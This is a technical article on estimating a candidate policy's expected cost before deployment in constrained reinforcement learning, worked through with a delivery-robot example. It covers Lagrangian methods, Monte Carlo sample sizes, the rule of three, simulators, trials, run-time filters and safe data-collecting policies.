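# Off-policy evaluation of policy cost in constrained reinforcement learning

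## Constrained decision problems and the cost of a policy

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost of its behaviour under a fixed limit. Reward measures how well the agent does its task, and cost measures something its designers want little of, such as collisions or motor wear. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how a policy would perform, using records that other policies produced. Designers can use it to estimate whether a new policy would stay within the cost limit before they run it.

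Many designers fold cost into the reward as a penalty. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives the example of a standard simulated task in which a humanoid learns to walk. The reward combines a bonus for staying upright with penalties for energy use and the force of each footfall, and designers must tune each term's coefficient by hand. Setting a limit on a separate cost replaces some of that tuning with a number that is easy to interpret.

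### States, policies and costs

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which most papers cite Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph. At each step t the agent is in a state s_t, which describes everything in the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action a_t, receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s_t and a_t. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. A trajectory that ends is called an episode, and its number of steps is the horizon.

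Chance enters at every step, so two runs of one policy can cost different amounts. The policy cost is the average over all the runs that could happen:

J_C(π) = E_π[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …]

Here E_π is the expectation when π acts, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. For episodes of limited length, γ can be 1, and J_C(π) is then the expected total cost per episode. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) connect the two versions in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* by showing that discounting by γ is equivalent to letting the episode stop after each step with probability 1 − γ.

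Whether an author means discounted or undiscounted cost can matter a good deal. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report undiscounted totals over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, but the algorithms they test learn from discounted totals. At γ = 0.99, the value in their own controller, a cost at step 500 has less than 1 percent of the weight of a cost at the start.

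The same sum with rewards in place of costs gives J(π), the expected return. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit, and the constrained problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy must satisfy all the limits at once.

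### A delivery robot

A robot meets 10 crossings on its route and drives over each one either fast or slow. It is "hurried" at a crossing if it drove fast at the previous one, and "calm" otherwise, including at the first crossing. Driving fast while hurried causes a collision with probability 0.02, and a collision has a cost of 1. Nothing else has a cost, a collision does not end the run, and there is no discounting. The state consists of the crossing's number and whether the robot is calm or hurried.

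Take a policy that drives fast with the same probability p at every crossing, whatever the state. At the first crossing the robot is calm and the expected cost is 0. At each of the other nine, the robot is hurried with probability p, because that is how often it drove fast one crossing earlier. It drives fast now with probability p, independently of the last choice. The chance of both is p², and the chance of a collision is 0.02p². Adding up the nine crossings gives

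J_C = 9 × 0.02 × p² = 0.18p²

The robot's owner has records from a policy with p = 0.5, which has a cost of 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045, or one collision in about 22 runs. The owner wants to switch to p = 0.9, which has a cost of 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.1458. This exceeds the limit d = 0.13 by about 12 percent, so the proposed policy is infeasible. The largest p that the limit allows is about 0.85. With p = 0.9, the robot would drive fast 1.8 times as often as before but collide 3.24 times as often, because the collision risk comes from pairs of fast crossings.

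### Value functions for cost

J_C gives a policy's cost as a single number. Most estimation methods also require information about where that cost comes from, and they use value functions to represent it. Achiam and colleagues define these functions for costs in the same way that the field defines them for rewards.

The cost value function V_C^π(s) is the expected future cost when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The cost action-value function Q_C^π(s, a) is the expected future cost when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows π from then on. Their difference is the cost advantage:

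A_C^π(s, a) = Q_C^π(s, a) − V_C^π(s)

A positive cost advantage means the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's actions have on average in that state. A cost critic is a learned approximation to Q_C.

In a problem with a fixed number of steps, the values also depend on how many steps remain, so *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives them a step index. If the robot drives slow at crossing 5 under the policy with p = 0.5, it is calm at crossing 6 and incurs no cost there. Crossings 7 to 10 each have an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, for a total of 0.02. If it drives fast at crossing 5, it arrives hurried at crossing 6, which adds an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 there. If it was already hurried at crossing 5, driving fast also adds an immediate cost of 0.02.

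| Condition at crossing 5 | V_C | Q_C, fast | Q_C, slow | A_C, fast | A_C, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.020 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| Hurried | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.020 | +0.015 | −0.015 |

Driving fast while calm never causes a collision, yet its advantage is positive, because it leaves the robot hurried at the next crossing.

One more object records where a policy spends its time. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, call it the discounted state visitation distribution:

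d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. (The superscript distinguishes d^π from the limit d.) Averaging the one-step cost over d^π and the policy's actions, then dividing by 1 − γ, gives J_C(π). Without discounting, the counterpart of d^π is the share of steps the agent spends in each state. The robot is hurried at 45 percent of crossings when p = 0.5 and at 81 percent when p = 0.9. So the new policy drives fast more often in a given state than the old one does, and it is also more often in the state where driving fast is dangerous.

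### The Lagrangian form

Many algorithms handle the constraint by turning it into a penalty whose weight they adjust during training. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

and the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises it. For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reads λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

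The multiplier λ is learned rather than fixed because choosing the right value in advance would require knowing the cost function. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each fast crossing, so that J = 10p, and consider only policies with a single p. At λ = 20 the best choice is p = 1, which has a cost of 0.18 and breaks the limit. At λ = 50 it is p ≈ 0.56, which has a cost of only 0.056 and is slower than the limit requires. The right value of λ is about 32.7, where the best p is 0.85 and the cost is at the limit.

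Tessler and colleagues had the same problem with six simulated robots whose average motor torque was limited to 25 percent. A fixed weight of 0.1 kept four of them within the limit and left two above it. One of those four, a running "half-cheetah", earned a reward of about zero. With an adaptive λ it earned 1,547, but its average torque was 26.7 percent, slightly over the limit.

The adaptive rule moves λ in proportion to the violation:

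λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. With η = 100, a robot at p = 0.9 would raise λ by 100 × (0.1458 − 0.13) = 1.58, and a robot at p = 0.5 would lower it by 8.5. Tessler and colleagues change λ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each price, and under stated assumptions they prove that the process settles on a feasible policy. The road there can be rough. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this rule adds up past violations, which makes the cost overshoot the limit and swing around it during training.

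The rule also requires J_C(π), which is unknown in practice. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, calls the textbook update an idealised template, which working algorithms approximate with sampled estimates. Algorithms that learn from stored data commonly train a cost critic and then update the policy and λ in turn, as *SGPC* (2026) describes. Any error in the cost estimate directly affects the update to λ. If the robot's trainer estimated the cost at p = 0.9 as 0.12, λ would fall by 1 when it should rise by 1.58.

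### Evaluating a policy and learning one

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the recorded data. It may be a mixture of policies, such as the successive versions of an agent in training. The candidate policy, which much of the literature calls the target policy, is the one whose cost we want to know. For the robot, the behaviour policy is p = 0.5 and the candidate policy is p = 0.9.

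Such data can be used for policy learning, which searches for a good policy, or for policy evaluation, which estimates the reward or cost of a fixed policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) names off-policy evaluation as the most common goal of statistical inference from data that a deployed system has collected. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats evaluation as strictly easier than learning, because evaluation needs data only on what the candidate policy would do, whereas finding the best policy requires data on what the best policy would do.

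Policy learning and evaluation are hard to separate. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that evaluation is part of many learning algorithms as well as a check before deployment. A constrained learner must evaluate both return and cost. An evaluator can run the candidate policy (on-policy evaluation) or use data recorded under the behaviour policy (off-policy evaluation), either by reweighting the data or by fitting value functions to it.

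### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

Each run of the robot costs 0, 1, or occasionally 2 or more, never 0.13, and the limit applies only to the average. Under the candidate policy, about 13.7 percent of runs include a collision. This is slightly below the expected number of collisions per run, 0.1458, because some runs include several. Wachi and colleagues show in general that the probability of anything unsafe happening in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe events. For rare events that cost 1 each, a limit on the expected cost therefore also limits the probability that any occur.

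A limit on expected cost guarantees much less about individual episodes when cost can accumulate within an episode. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

Their experiments show the same pattern in trained policies. On a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25, policies from the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. These are averages over only three training runs, but the gap is large. The high costs did not come with better performance, since the policies' return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms tested. The Lagrangian update does not prevent this, because it changes λ by the same amount for two policies with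 the same mean cost, however differently their costs are spread.

The average can hide more than bad episodes. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. J_C also averages over starting states, an issue that *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) raises. If half of the robot's runs began hurried, a policy with p = 0.82 would have an expected cost of 0.121 from a calm start and 0.137 from a hurried one. The average, 0.129, is within the limit, but the expected cost from a hurried start is above it.

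Wachi and colleagues list stricter formulations, which limit the expected cost of every step, limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. Other authors limit the tail of the cost distribution. If the robot had to keep the cost of every run under 0.13 with certainty, it could never drive fast while hurried. It could at best alternate, making five fast crossings out of ten instead of the about 8.5 allowed by the limit on the average. The expected-cost form remains among the most popular, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to its mathematical similarity to the reward objective. Any method that estimates an expected return can also estimate an expected cost if c replaces r.

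## Why the cost must be estimated before the policy runs

Calculating the robot's policy cost took one line of arithmetic because the example included the collision probability. A real owner would not know that probability, and the most direct way to learn a policy's cost is to run the policy and count the collisions. The argument for estimating the cost beforehand rests on four premises, each with a serious objection.

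### The argument

The cost limit applies to every policy that acts, including those an agent tries while it is still learning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) states the field's goal as satisfying the constraint during data collection as well as deployment. Achiam and colleagues, who proposed constrained policy optimization, give the example of an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product. The arm could damage the plant or injure someone nearby long before it has learned the task.

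A candidate policy is feasible only if its own cost is within the limit. It may exceed the limit even though the policy that produced the robot's records stays well within it.

Running a candidate policy to measure its cost may cause the harm that the cost limit exists to prevent. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) say that running a policy is sometimes expensive, risky, unethical or illegal, and that controlled experiments are often hard to arrange in medicine and public policy.

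Finally, the available data come from other policies, often the system already in use. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) covers learning from a fixed set of records, which may come from several policies, and those policies may have broken the limits.

If all four premises hold, the candidate's cost must be inferred from data that other policies produced, which is called off-policy evaluation. Achiam and colleagues reach this conclusion for a single training step. Ideally, each step would pick the best policy among those close to the current one and within the cost limit. To do so, the algorithm must determine whether a proposed policy meets the limit, using samples from the current policy. They consider this evaluation hard enough to avoid, so they replace the cost with a local surrogate function.

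Le and colleagues explain why a policy's cost must be estimated from recorded data by contrasting the problem with supervised learning. One can check whether a classifier satisfies a constraint by passing the training data through it, because the classifier's outputs do not change the data. But a policy's actions change which states come next, so a robot's records might contain fewer hurried crossings, for example, than a candidate policy would meet. Jiang and Li name guaranteeing safety before deployment as an important motive for off-policy evaluation, and add that such a guarantee requires a measure of the estimate's uncertainty as well as the estimate.

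### Three uses of the estimate

A learner first needs the estimate to choose an update. Estimation is easiest at this stage because the candidate policy is usually close to the current one and the data are fresh. A mistake also shows up soon, because the next batch of data comes from the policy that the learner accepted. If that policy turns out to be infeasible, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues has a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost until the policy is feasible again, but this step starts after the infeasible policy has already acted.

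Lagrangian methods also use the estimate to adjust λ, so an error in it affects the next policy. Suppose λ is 30.9, at which the robot's best choice is p = 0.9, and this policy is over the cost limit. An accurate cost estimate would raise λ to 32.4, and the next policy would slow the robot down to p = 0.86. An estimate of 0.12 would instead lower λ to 29.9, and the next policy would speed the robot up to p = 0.93, with a cost of 0.156, which is further over the limit.

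The last use is approving a policy for deployment. The candidate may differ greatly from the policy that produced the records, and the decision may be hard to reverse. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested the method from *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* on a real system that bids for advertising, where the acting policy cannot change during each long round of data collection. A policy approved by mistake would therefore run for the whole round.

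The algorithm of Le and colleagues uses the estimate in several of these ways. In each round, it learns a policy from the records, estimates that policy's cost with a learned value function (fitted Q evaluation), and uses the result to adjust λ and decide whether to stop. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it has learned, but a user who wants a single policy can pick one by its estimated reward and cost. Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 64 squares, where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes. The records were 5,000 runs of a policy that fell into a hole somewhat more than 13 percent of the time, and the limit was 10 percent. When they ran the learned policies in the simulator, all of them met the limit. This is a favourable case because the records were plentiful and the grid was small.

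### Why cost needs a more accurate estimate than reward

An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount does not change how the policies rank, but it can change which ones appear to meet the cost limit. If every estimate of the robot's return is too low by 2, the policy with p = 0.9 scores 7 instead of 9 and the one with p = 0.5 scores 3 instead of 5, so an owner who only wanted the fastest policy would make the same choice. Subtracting 0.0258 from every cost estimate also preserves the ranking, but it lowers the estimate for p = 0.9 to 0.12. Every policy up to p = 0.93 then appears to meet the limit, although only those up to p = 0.85 do.

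Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each estimate is used. Very inaccurate reward estimates can still improve a policy if they rank the actions correctly, whereas the update of λ compares the estimated cost with an absolute threshold. Wu and colleagues also note that if an algorithm fully optimised λ for a given policy, λ would be infinite when the estimated cost is above the limit and zero when it is below. An arbitrarily small error could then switch λ between zero and infinity.

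The same asymmetry holds for proportional errors. If the trainer estimates every reward at twice its true value, λ settles at about 65 instead of 32.7, and the robot still ends up at p = 0.85. If the trainer estimates every cost 18 percent too low, enough to turn 0.1458 into 0.12, the robot ends up at about p = 0.94 with a true cost of 0.158. Reward errors can still change the ranking of policies if they differ from policy to policy.

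The closer a policy's cost is to the limit, the more accurate the estimate must be. The owner would wrongly reject the policy with p = 0.5 only if the estimate were almost three times the true cost, but would wrongly accept the policy with p = 0.9 if the estimate were 11 percent too low. But a constrained learner spends much of its time near the limit. When more reward means more cost, as it does for the robot, the best feasible policy is exactly at the limit.

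*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers and returns the one with the highest score, but beyond some N the results can be worse than a single answer. In simulations with a deliberately distorted reward estimate, none of the estimator-based rules for choosing N did harm until the distortion was large enough to push N past that point. The paper therefore evaluates the quality of an estimate separately from the quality of the decision based on it.

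The difference between order and magnitude also affects what data a designer has to collect. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from pairs of trajectory segments in which a label marks the safer one. These labels rank segments without measuring their cost, so however many are collected, they cannot establish whether a trajectory is within the budget. The method therefore also uses labels that record whether a trajectory's total cost exceeded the budget.

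### Accepting an unsafe policy and rejecting a safe one

A check on the cost can go wrong in two ways. The default assumption in a safety check is that the candidate policy is infeasible, so a false positive accepts an infeasible policy and a false negative rejects a feasible one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same standard statistical terms for comparing robot policies in trials, where a false positive is a report that the new policy is better when it is not, and a false negative is a failure to notice that it is better.

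Suppose the robot's cost estimates can be off by 0.0258 in either direction. If the estimate for p = 0.9 is too low, the owner accepts that policy, and the robot exceeds the limit by about one collision every 63 runs. If the estimate for p = 0.8 is too high, at 0.141 instead of the true 0.1152, the owner rejects that policy, stays with p = 0.5, and gives up three fast crossings per run. Running the accepted policy produces data that eventually reveals the first mistake, but the second can go unnoticed indefinitely because the rejected policy never runs.

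Common measures of accuracy do not distinguish an estimator that underrates good policies from one that overrates bad policies. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, construct one estimator of each kind, with the same mean squared error, rank correlation with the true values, and success at finding the best policy. If each is used to pick three policies for a live test, users get worse policies from the estimator that overrates bad ones.

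Both errors appear in a recommender-system experiment in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025). A new policy could recommend items that the old one had never shown, and it counted as safe if its value stayed above a threshold close to the old policy's value. Two standard learning methods without a safety check produced an unsafe policy in all 30 repetitions with data from each of three old policies. A method that required a cautious estimate to exceed the threshold produced no unsafe policies. But its policies recommended new items only 1 to 9 percent of the time, and in a companion experiment they hardly recommended them even when the old policy was far worse than random choice. The old data contained nothing about the new items, so the method's estimate could not include any value from recommending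 them.

A more cautious check accepts fewer bad policies but rejects more good ones. Jiang and Li had an agent adopt a new policy only if its estimated value, minus a margin for uncertainty, exceeded the current policy's value. When most candidates were good, the agent did best with no margin. When Jiang and Li deliberately trained the candidates to be bad, smaller margins led to worse policies. Someone who approves policies does not know in advance which situation applies.

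### Simulators

The owner can run the candidate policy in a simulator without hurting anyone, and collect data from the candidate itself. If the simulator is accurate, off-policy evaluation is unnecessary. Research on safe reinforcement learning relies on this. For example, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a benchmark that counts a policy as safe if its cost is within the limit, and measures that cost over 20 simulated episodes per policy. The simulator is accurate by definition in this case, because the simulated task is the whole problem.

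If a policy will run outside the simulator, the simulator must estimate its cost accurately near the limit. If a simulator of the robot's route used a collision probability of 0.0178 instead of 0.02, the infeasible candidate would appear to meet the limit. If that probability comes from engineering knowledge or crash tests, the simulator provides evidence that isn't in the records. If it was fitted to the records, running the candidate in the simulator is a form of off-policy evaluation. Jiang and Li class this as one of the two main approaches to off-policy evaluation and warn that its bias is generally hard to quantify.

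The strongest guarantee that Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* assumes that their learned simulator captures the true dynamics. They say this rarely holds in practice, and they note that errors accumulate over longer simulated runs. Checking the simulator's cost estimate for a candidate policy against its real cost would mean running the policy. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) observes that this problem is general, because measuring an estimator's error is another off-policy evaluation problem.

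### Supervised trials

A short trial works well when the harm is small and reversible. If the cost were wear on the robot's motors, the owner could try p = 0.9 for a week. But when the cost is collisions, 20 runs at p = 0.9 would cause about 2.9 on average, compared with 0.9 under the old policy. The trial also would not reliably show that the policy is infeasible, because the observed average would fall below the limit about 44 percent of the time.

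Supervision reduces the harm but also changes what the trial measures. Xue and colleagues describe robot data collection in which people stop the robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle, so the records contain few or no collisions. If the supervisor always braked in time, the trial would record a cost of 0 for p = 0.9, which is the cost of the policy and the supervisor together. The owner could count interventions instead, but would then need to know how many prevented a collision.

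Trials also work better after an estimate than in place of one. The 2023 paper by Kiyohara and colleagues recommends first removing harmful candidates by off-policy evaluation, then testing the remaining ones on a limited number of users. New data can also be collected without running the candidate. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) designs a separate, safe policy that gathers the data most useful for the evaluation. The paper covers only bandit problems, in which actions do not affect later states. In some of these problems, for instance when some actions have much noisier outcomes than others, running the candidate would not be the most efficient way to evaluate it.

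### Run-time filters

A filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. The filtered policy can therefore have a low cost even if the candidate policy would have a high cost without the filter. Achiam and colleagues mention a design like this, in which a neural network learns to propose actions and a planning algorithm that involves no learning makes the final choice.

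The robot is well suited to a filter because the dangerous action is easy to recognise and driving slow is always possible and safe. A filter that forbids fast driving while hurried brings the cost to zero, even though the limit allows some risk. It also reduces the candidate's fast crossings from 9 per run to about 4.9, slightly fewer than under the policy the candidate was meant to replace.

Many systems don't always have a safe action available. Xue and colleagues point to states that satisfy the constraint now but lead to a violation within a few steps whatever the agent does, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. A filter that checks only one step ahead lets the robot enter such a state and then has no safe action left to substitute. The filter has to check further ahead, which requires a prediction of future cost.

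A filter that allows risk up to a budget, instead of forbidding all risk, also needs a cost estimate in advance. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tracks the cost so far in each episode and switches to a known cautious policy when necessary. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps every episode within the constraint with high probability. But the algorithm needs a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would cost from each state. Estimating the cost of this one fixed policy is often easier than estimating the cost of each new candidate, since the fixed policy may already have a long record.

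### Tolerating violations during training

The remaining objection is that the limit need not apply during learning, which is clearly true when the intermediate policies never act. In another of Le and colleagues' experiments, a simulated racing car had a limit on braking, and several early policies broke the limit before the algorithm found one that met it. The algorithm learned from stored records, so those early policies did not have to drive the car.

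When intermediate policies do act, the objection depends on the harm they cause being acceptable and on training ending in a feasible policy. Lagrangian methods rest on the same assumptions, because their guarantees cover only the policy at convergence. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with an adaptive λ. Its cost stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th iteration, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ could follow. Starting with a very high λ prevented violations in simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

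A designer can also openly allow some violations by applying the limit to an average over time. In their 2025 recommender paper, Kiyohara and colleagues spread learning over a few deployments and require the average value of those deployments to stay above the threshold, so a good early deployment leaves room for a riskier one later. With five deployments instead of one, the policies chose new items more often. They were unsafe in 2 of 30 repetitions when the old policy was already nearly optimal, and in none otherwise. Under such a rule, the robot's owner could run p = 0.5 for one month and p = 0.9 for the next, at an average cost of about 0.095. Anyone who uses the crossings only in the second month faces a risk above the limit. The owner still needs to estimate the cost of p = 0.9 before the second month starts, to check that the first month left enough room for it.

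## Estimating cost by running the policy

On-policy Monte Carlo is the direct method of running a policy and averaging its costs. The evaluator runs the candidate policy π n times, adds up the cost within each run to get the totals C_1, …, C_n, and takes their mean:

Ĵ_C(π) = (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_n) / n

J_C(π) is defined as the expected total cost of a run, so the mean total over n runs is an unbiased estimate of it for any n. If the runs are independent and the total cost of one run has variance σ², the standard error of the mean is σ/√n. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. The evaluator can estimate σ from the totals from the same runs.

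The estimator uses only these totals, so the robot's owner needs no model of how collisions happen, and the method still works if the recorded states leave out something important, such as the weather. The owner also doesn't need an importance ratio, which corrects for data that another policy produced, because the candidate chose all the actions. The runs must be complete and take place under the conditions in which the policy will be used. If an evaluator stops measuring a discounted cost after T steps, the estimate can be too low by up to γ^T/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step cost. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this is less than half a percent of that one-step cost.

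### How many collisions an accurate estimate takes

For the policy with p = 0.9, the variance of a single run's cost is about 0.144, so σ is about 0.38. After 100 runs the standard error is 0.038, more than twice the difference of 0.0158 between the policy's cost and the limit. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the owner needs

n = 4σ² / (J_C − d)² = 4 × 0.144 / 0.0158² ≈ 2,300 runs

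These runs cause about 340 collisions, compared with about 100 if the robot had kept driving at p = 0.5. With this many runs, the observed average would fall below the limit only about 2 percent of the time. But an owner who rejects a policy only when its observed average is two standard errors above the limit would reject this one just half the time. Rejecting it almost always would take four times as many runs and cause over 1,300 collisions.

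The same calculation shows how quickly the test grows near the limit:

| Policy | True cost | Runs for two standard errors | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.045 | 25 | 1 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.1152 | 2,100 | 240 |
| p = 0.86 | 0.1331 | 54,000 | 7,200 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.1458 | 2,300 | 340 |

When nearly every run costs 0 or 1, and few cost 1, the variance is close to the mean. The expected number of collisions in the test is then about 4/g², where g is the gap between the policy's cost and the limit, as a fraction of the policy's cost. For p = 0.9, g is 10.8 percent, which gives the 340 collisions. For a given g, this number doesn't depend on the collision probability. If a stricter safety standard made the limit 100 times lower, and collisions were 100 times rarer, the owner would need about 230,000 runs and would still cause about 340 collisions.

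*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives figures for a robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. On average, it takes roughly 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. Even with 100 failures, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 10 percent of its value.

### When no failure occurs

If failures are rare enough, a trial may not contain any. The estimated cost and the standard error calculated from the totals are then both 0, which makes the estimate look certain.

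If a policy completes n independent runs without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate. A policy that fails with probability q per run has probability (1 − q)^n of no failure in n runs. For small q this is about e^(−nq), which equals 5 percent when nq is about 3. After 100 collision-free runs, for example, a robot's collision rate could still be 3 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report series of more than 30 patients without complications.

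*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without causing an accident for the maker to be reasonably confident of this.

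Running a policy to estimate its cost can miss rare failures. One trained agent, a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent's whole training took. Most evaluations are much shorter than training, so most would have found no falls.

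The bound 3/n is easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose one policy has no collisions in 300 runs and another has two. An owner who enters 3/300 for the first and 2/300 for the second would conclude that the policy with the better record is more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and also against combining several bounds, which makes the result even more pessimistic. The robot can collide at nine of its crossings. If it has no collision in n runs, adding up a separate bound for each crossing gives 27/n, although the same runs support a bound of 3/n for the whole route. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue more generally that deliberately conservative figures can lead to worse decisions later. They prefer a Bayesian estimate that includes whatever else is known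 about the risk. That seems right for comparing policies, though the answer then depends on the quality of the prior information.

### A new batch for every candidate

On-policy Monte Carlo uses only total costs, so it can't carry information from one policy to another. If the owner rejects p = 0.9 and considers p = 0.86, the 2,300 runs already made don't count towards the 54,000 needed to evaluate the new policy. Reusing the earlier runs would require an assumption about how the two policies are related or a correction for their different actions.

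This is a serious problem for training, because every update produces a new policy to evaluate. A learner that made 1,000 updates and used 2,300 runs for each would need 2.3 million runs. In practice, learners use much smaller batches, which give noisier estimates. The robot's trainer might use 100 runs per update. With the step size η = 100 from the earlier example, the standard error of 0.038 would then cause a typical error of 3.8 in each change to λ. The correct change at p = 0.9 is an increase of only 1.58, so λ would often move in the wrong direction. A smaller step size averages the noise over many updates, but the policy changes in the meantime, so the average mixes the costs of different policies.

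Choosing among finished policies has the same difficulty. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the test could not rank those 36. The latest version was not a safe default either, because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training. To get reference values for the comparison, they ran each version 160,000 times. This took 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time, which would be impossible with a physical robot.

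### Collecting better data than the candidate would

Another policy's runs are sometimes better data for evaluating a policy than its own, for example in bandit problems with noisy actions. If most of a candidate policy π's actions have outcomes close to zero, most of its runs provide little information about its average outcome. A behaviour policy μ can take the actions with large outcomes more often, and multiplying each outcome by the importance ratio π(a)/μ(a) keeps the estimate unbiased.

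For a single choice with known outcomes r(a), the reweighted outcome has the variance

Σ_a π(a)² r(a)² / μ(a) − J(π)²

Only the first term depends on μ, and it is smallest when μ(a) is proportional to π(a)|r(a)|. The best data-collecting policy therefore favours actions that the candidate takes often or that have large outcomes. It can skip actions whose outcome is zero.

Such a policy may be dangerous to run, since nothing in the formula discourages costly actions. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025) adds the constraint that, from every state and at every step, the data-collecting policy's expected future cost must be at most (1 + ε) times the candidate's. The method works backwards from the last step and replaces r(a)² with a quantity that also includes the variance from later steps. Each step is then a convex optimisation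 problem that standard software can solve. The candidate itself always meets the constraint, so a solution always exists, and the solution's variance is never higher than that of on-policy evaluation.

The constraint is relative to the candidate's cost because a fixed limit might be impossible to meet. As a result, if the candidate is infeasible, the policy that collects data about it could also exceed the cost limit. For example, p = 0.9 is over the limit, and even with ε = 0, the policy that collects data about it could cost as much.

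Chen, Liu and Zhang tested the method with ε = 0 on grid worlds with up to 27,000 states and on five simulated robots, with 30 candidate policies in each environment. On the grids, it matched the accuracy of on-policy evaluation at about half the total cost. The table below gives the robot results relative to on-policy evaluation, which is set to 1. The last column shows an earlier method that minimises variance without a safety constraint.

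| Simulated robot | Variance | Cost per episode | Total cost for equal accuracy | Total cost without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.835 | 0.897 | 0.746 | 1.136 |
| Hopper | 0.596 | 0.930 | 0.552 | 0.824 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.778 | 0.876 | 0.681 | 1.014 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.439 | 0.961 | 0.425 | 0.615 |
| Walker | 0.728 | 0.953 | 0.694 | 1.031 |

The total cost is roughly the product of the two columns before it, since the variance determines how many episodes the evaluator needs. The unconstrained method had slightly lower variance on every robot, but its episodes incurred 40 to 74 percent more cost than the candidate's. On three of the five robots, it therefore incurred more total cost than running the candidate.

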